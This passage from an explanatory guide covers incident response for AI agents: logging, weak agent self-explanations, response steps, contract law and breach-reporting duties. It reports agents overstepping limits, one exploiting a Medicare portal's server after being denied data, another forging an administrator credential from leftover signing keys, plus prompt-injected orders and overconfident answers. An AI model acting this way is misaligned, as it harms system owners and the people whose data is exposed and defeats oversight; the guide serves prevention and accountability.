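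Companies often find an incident months later, so they need to keep records for a long time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Searching old records can be expensive. OpenAI has said it is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The booking company's records would be far smaller, but labelling each entry with the task and the identity used would still make them quicker to search.

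### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent asked to explain its actions after an incident will usually answer fluently, but its explanation may be wrong. The model writes the explanation afterwards from the text available to it, and has no separate memory of how it arrived at the earlier action. A leading question such as "Why did you ignore the rule?" may also prompt the model to apologise simply because the question implies fault. Models don't reliably signal their doubts either. When Anthropic inspected more than a million of Opus 5's training records, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

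An agent's explanation can still help investigators decide what to check. If it cites a supplier's instruction as the reason for a bad order, they can check whether the agent had read that instruction before it acted. They can then rerun the task several times each with and without the supplier's text. If the agent places the bad order in eight of ten runs with the text and none of ten without it, the text probably influenced the order, regardless of the agent's explanation.

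### The response, in order

When something goes wrong, the company should start these steps in the following order:

1. Revoke credentials.
2. Stop queued actions.
3. Preserve the records.
4. Reverse what it can.
5. Notify those affected.

The company should revoke credentials first, because stopping one copy of the agent leaves other copies running, and an intruder may also have the key. It has to revoke any keys that the agent found or created, too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, one of OpenAI's models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Someone should then try each revoked key to confirm that it no longer works. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token and thought they had finished.

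Revoking a key doesn't cancel actions the agent has already started. A payment may be waiting for the bank's next run, a release may be halfway through the pipeline, and a deletion may still be in its 48-hour delay. The company should stop these actions, then copy the logs and the sandbox before anyone resets the machine. Restarting everything from a clean state first is quicker but can destroy the evidence of how the agent went wrong.

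Reversing an agent's actions might mean recalling a payment, returning goods, withdrawing a release or restoring data from an isolated backup. Recalling a payment is urgent, so one person should phone the bank while another copies the logs. Nobody can reverse a leak, but the people affected can change their passwords if they know about it, so the company should send them a first notice without waiting for the other steps to finish. The notice can give the time of the leak, the systems involved and what the company doesn't know yet.

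### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

Late detection can cause problems even when the damage is small, as an incident in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server run instructions without an account or password, then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

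| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the access | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days |
| OpenAI investigates | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email waits in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

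For those first twelve weeks, the agency that runs the portal couldn't fix the flaw because it didn't know about it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. If the portal had held patients' records, someone could have read them without the patients knowing for all that time.

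Nearly two thirds of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI noticed anything, so live monitoring would have saved the most time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had since added monitoring with alarms. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon has since said it is better to give notice with partial information. The last delays came partly from using an inbox meant for public tip-offs. A phone call to the agency's security team could have avoided that part of the delay.

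### Whom an agent's order binds

A company usually can't escape an order just because software placed it. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes such contracts, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act prevents a party from voiding a contract solely because no person reviewed each automated step.

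These laws leave most questions about mistakes to ordinary contract law. If the agent orders 400 lamps instead of 40, the company's best argument is often that the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held an exchange to trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price, because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known that the other side was making a mistake. The court relied on the programs being deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input), so its reasoning may not apply to language models.

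Courts have not settled how to treat an order caused by a prompt injection. A seller who planted the injection would probably struggle to enforce the order, since contract law generally protects people from the other side's fraud. An innocent seller who received a normal order through the company's login has a much stronger claim. In the European Union, national contract law decides most of these questions. Consumers there can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but companies have no such general right.

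### Who must report a breach

Most reporting duties fall on the organization that holds the data.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A company that decides how personal data is used | The data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely; also the people affected if the risk is high |
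| European Union | A company that handles personal data for others | The company it works for, without undue delay |
| United States | Organizations covered by state breach laws, which exist in all 50 states | Affected residents and often a state official; deadlines vary |
| United States | Companies listed on a stock exchange | Investors, within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material |
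| Australia | Organizations covered by the Privacy Act | The privacy regulator and the people affected, as soon as practicable, if serious harm is likely |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule applies. If the maintenance agent leaked bookings made by European clients' staff, the booking company would probably have been handling that data on its clients' behalf. In that case, it would have to tell the clients, and each would decide whether it had to notify its authority.

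These duties leave a gap when an agent breaks into someone else's system, because the agent's operator doesn't hold the data. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims there was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California has required developers of frontier models to report certain "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably fall outside it.

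On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to explore an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The prime minister has promised that reporting will be mandatory, but the government doesn't plan to introduce the bill until 2027. The proposals concern AI developers, so a company that only runs an agent would have to check whether the bill covers it.
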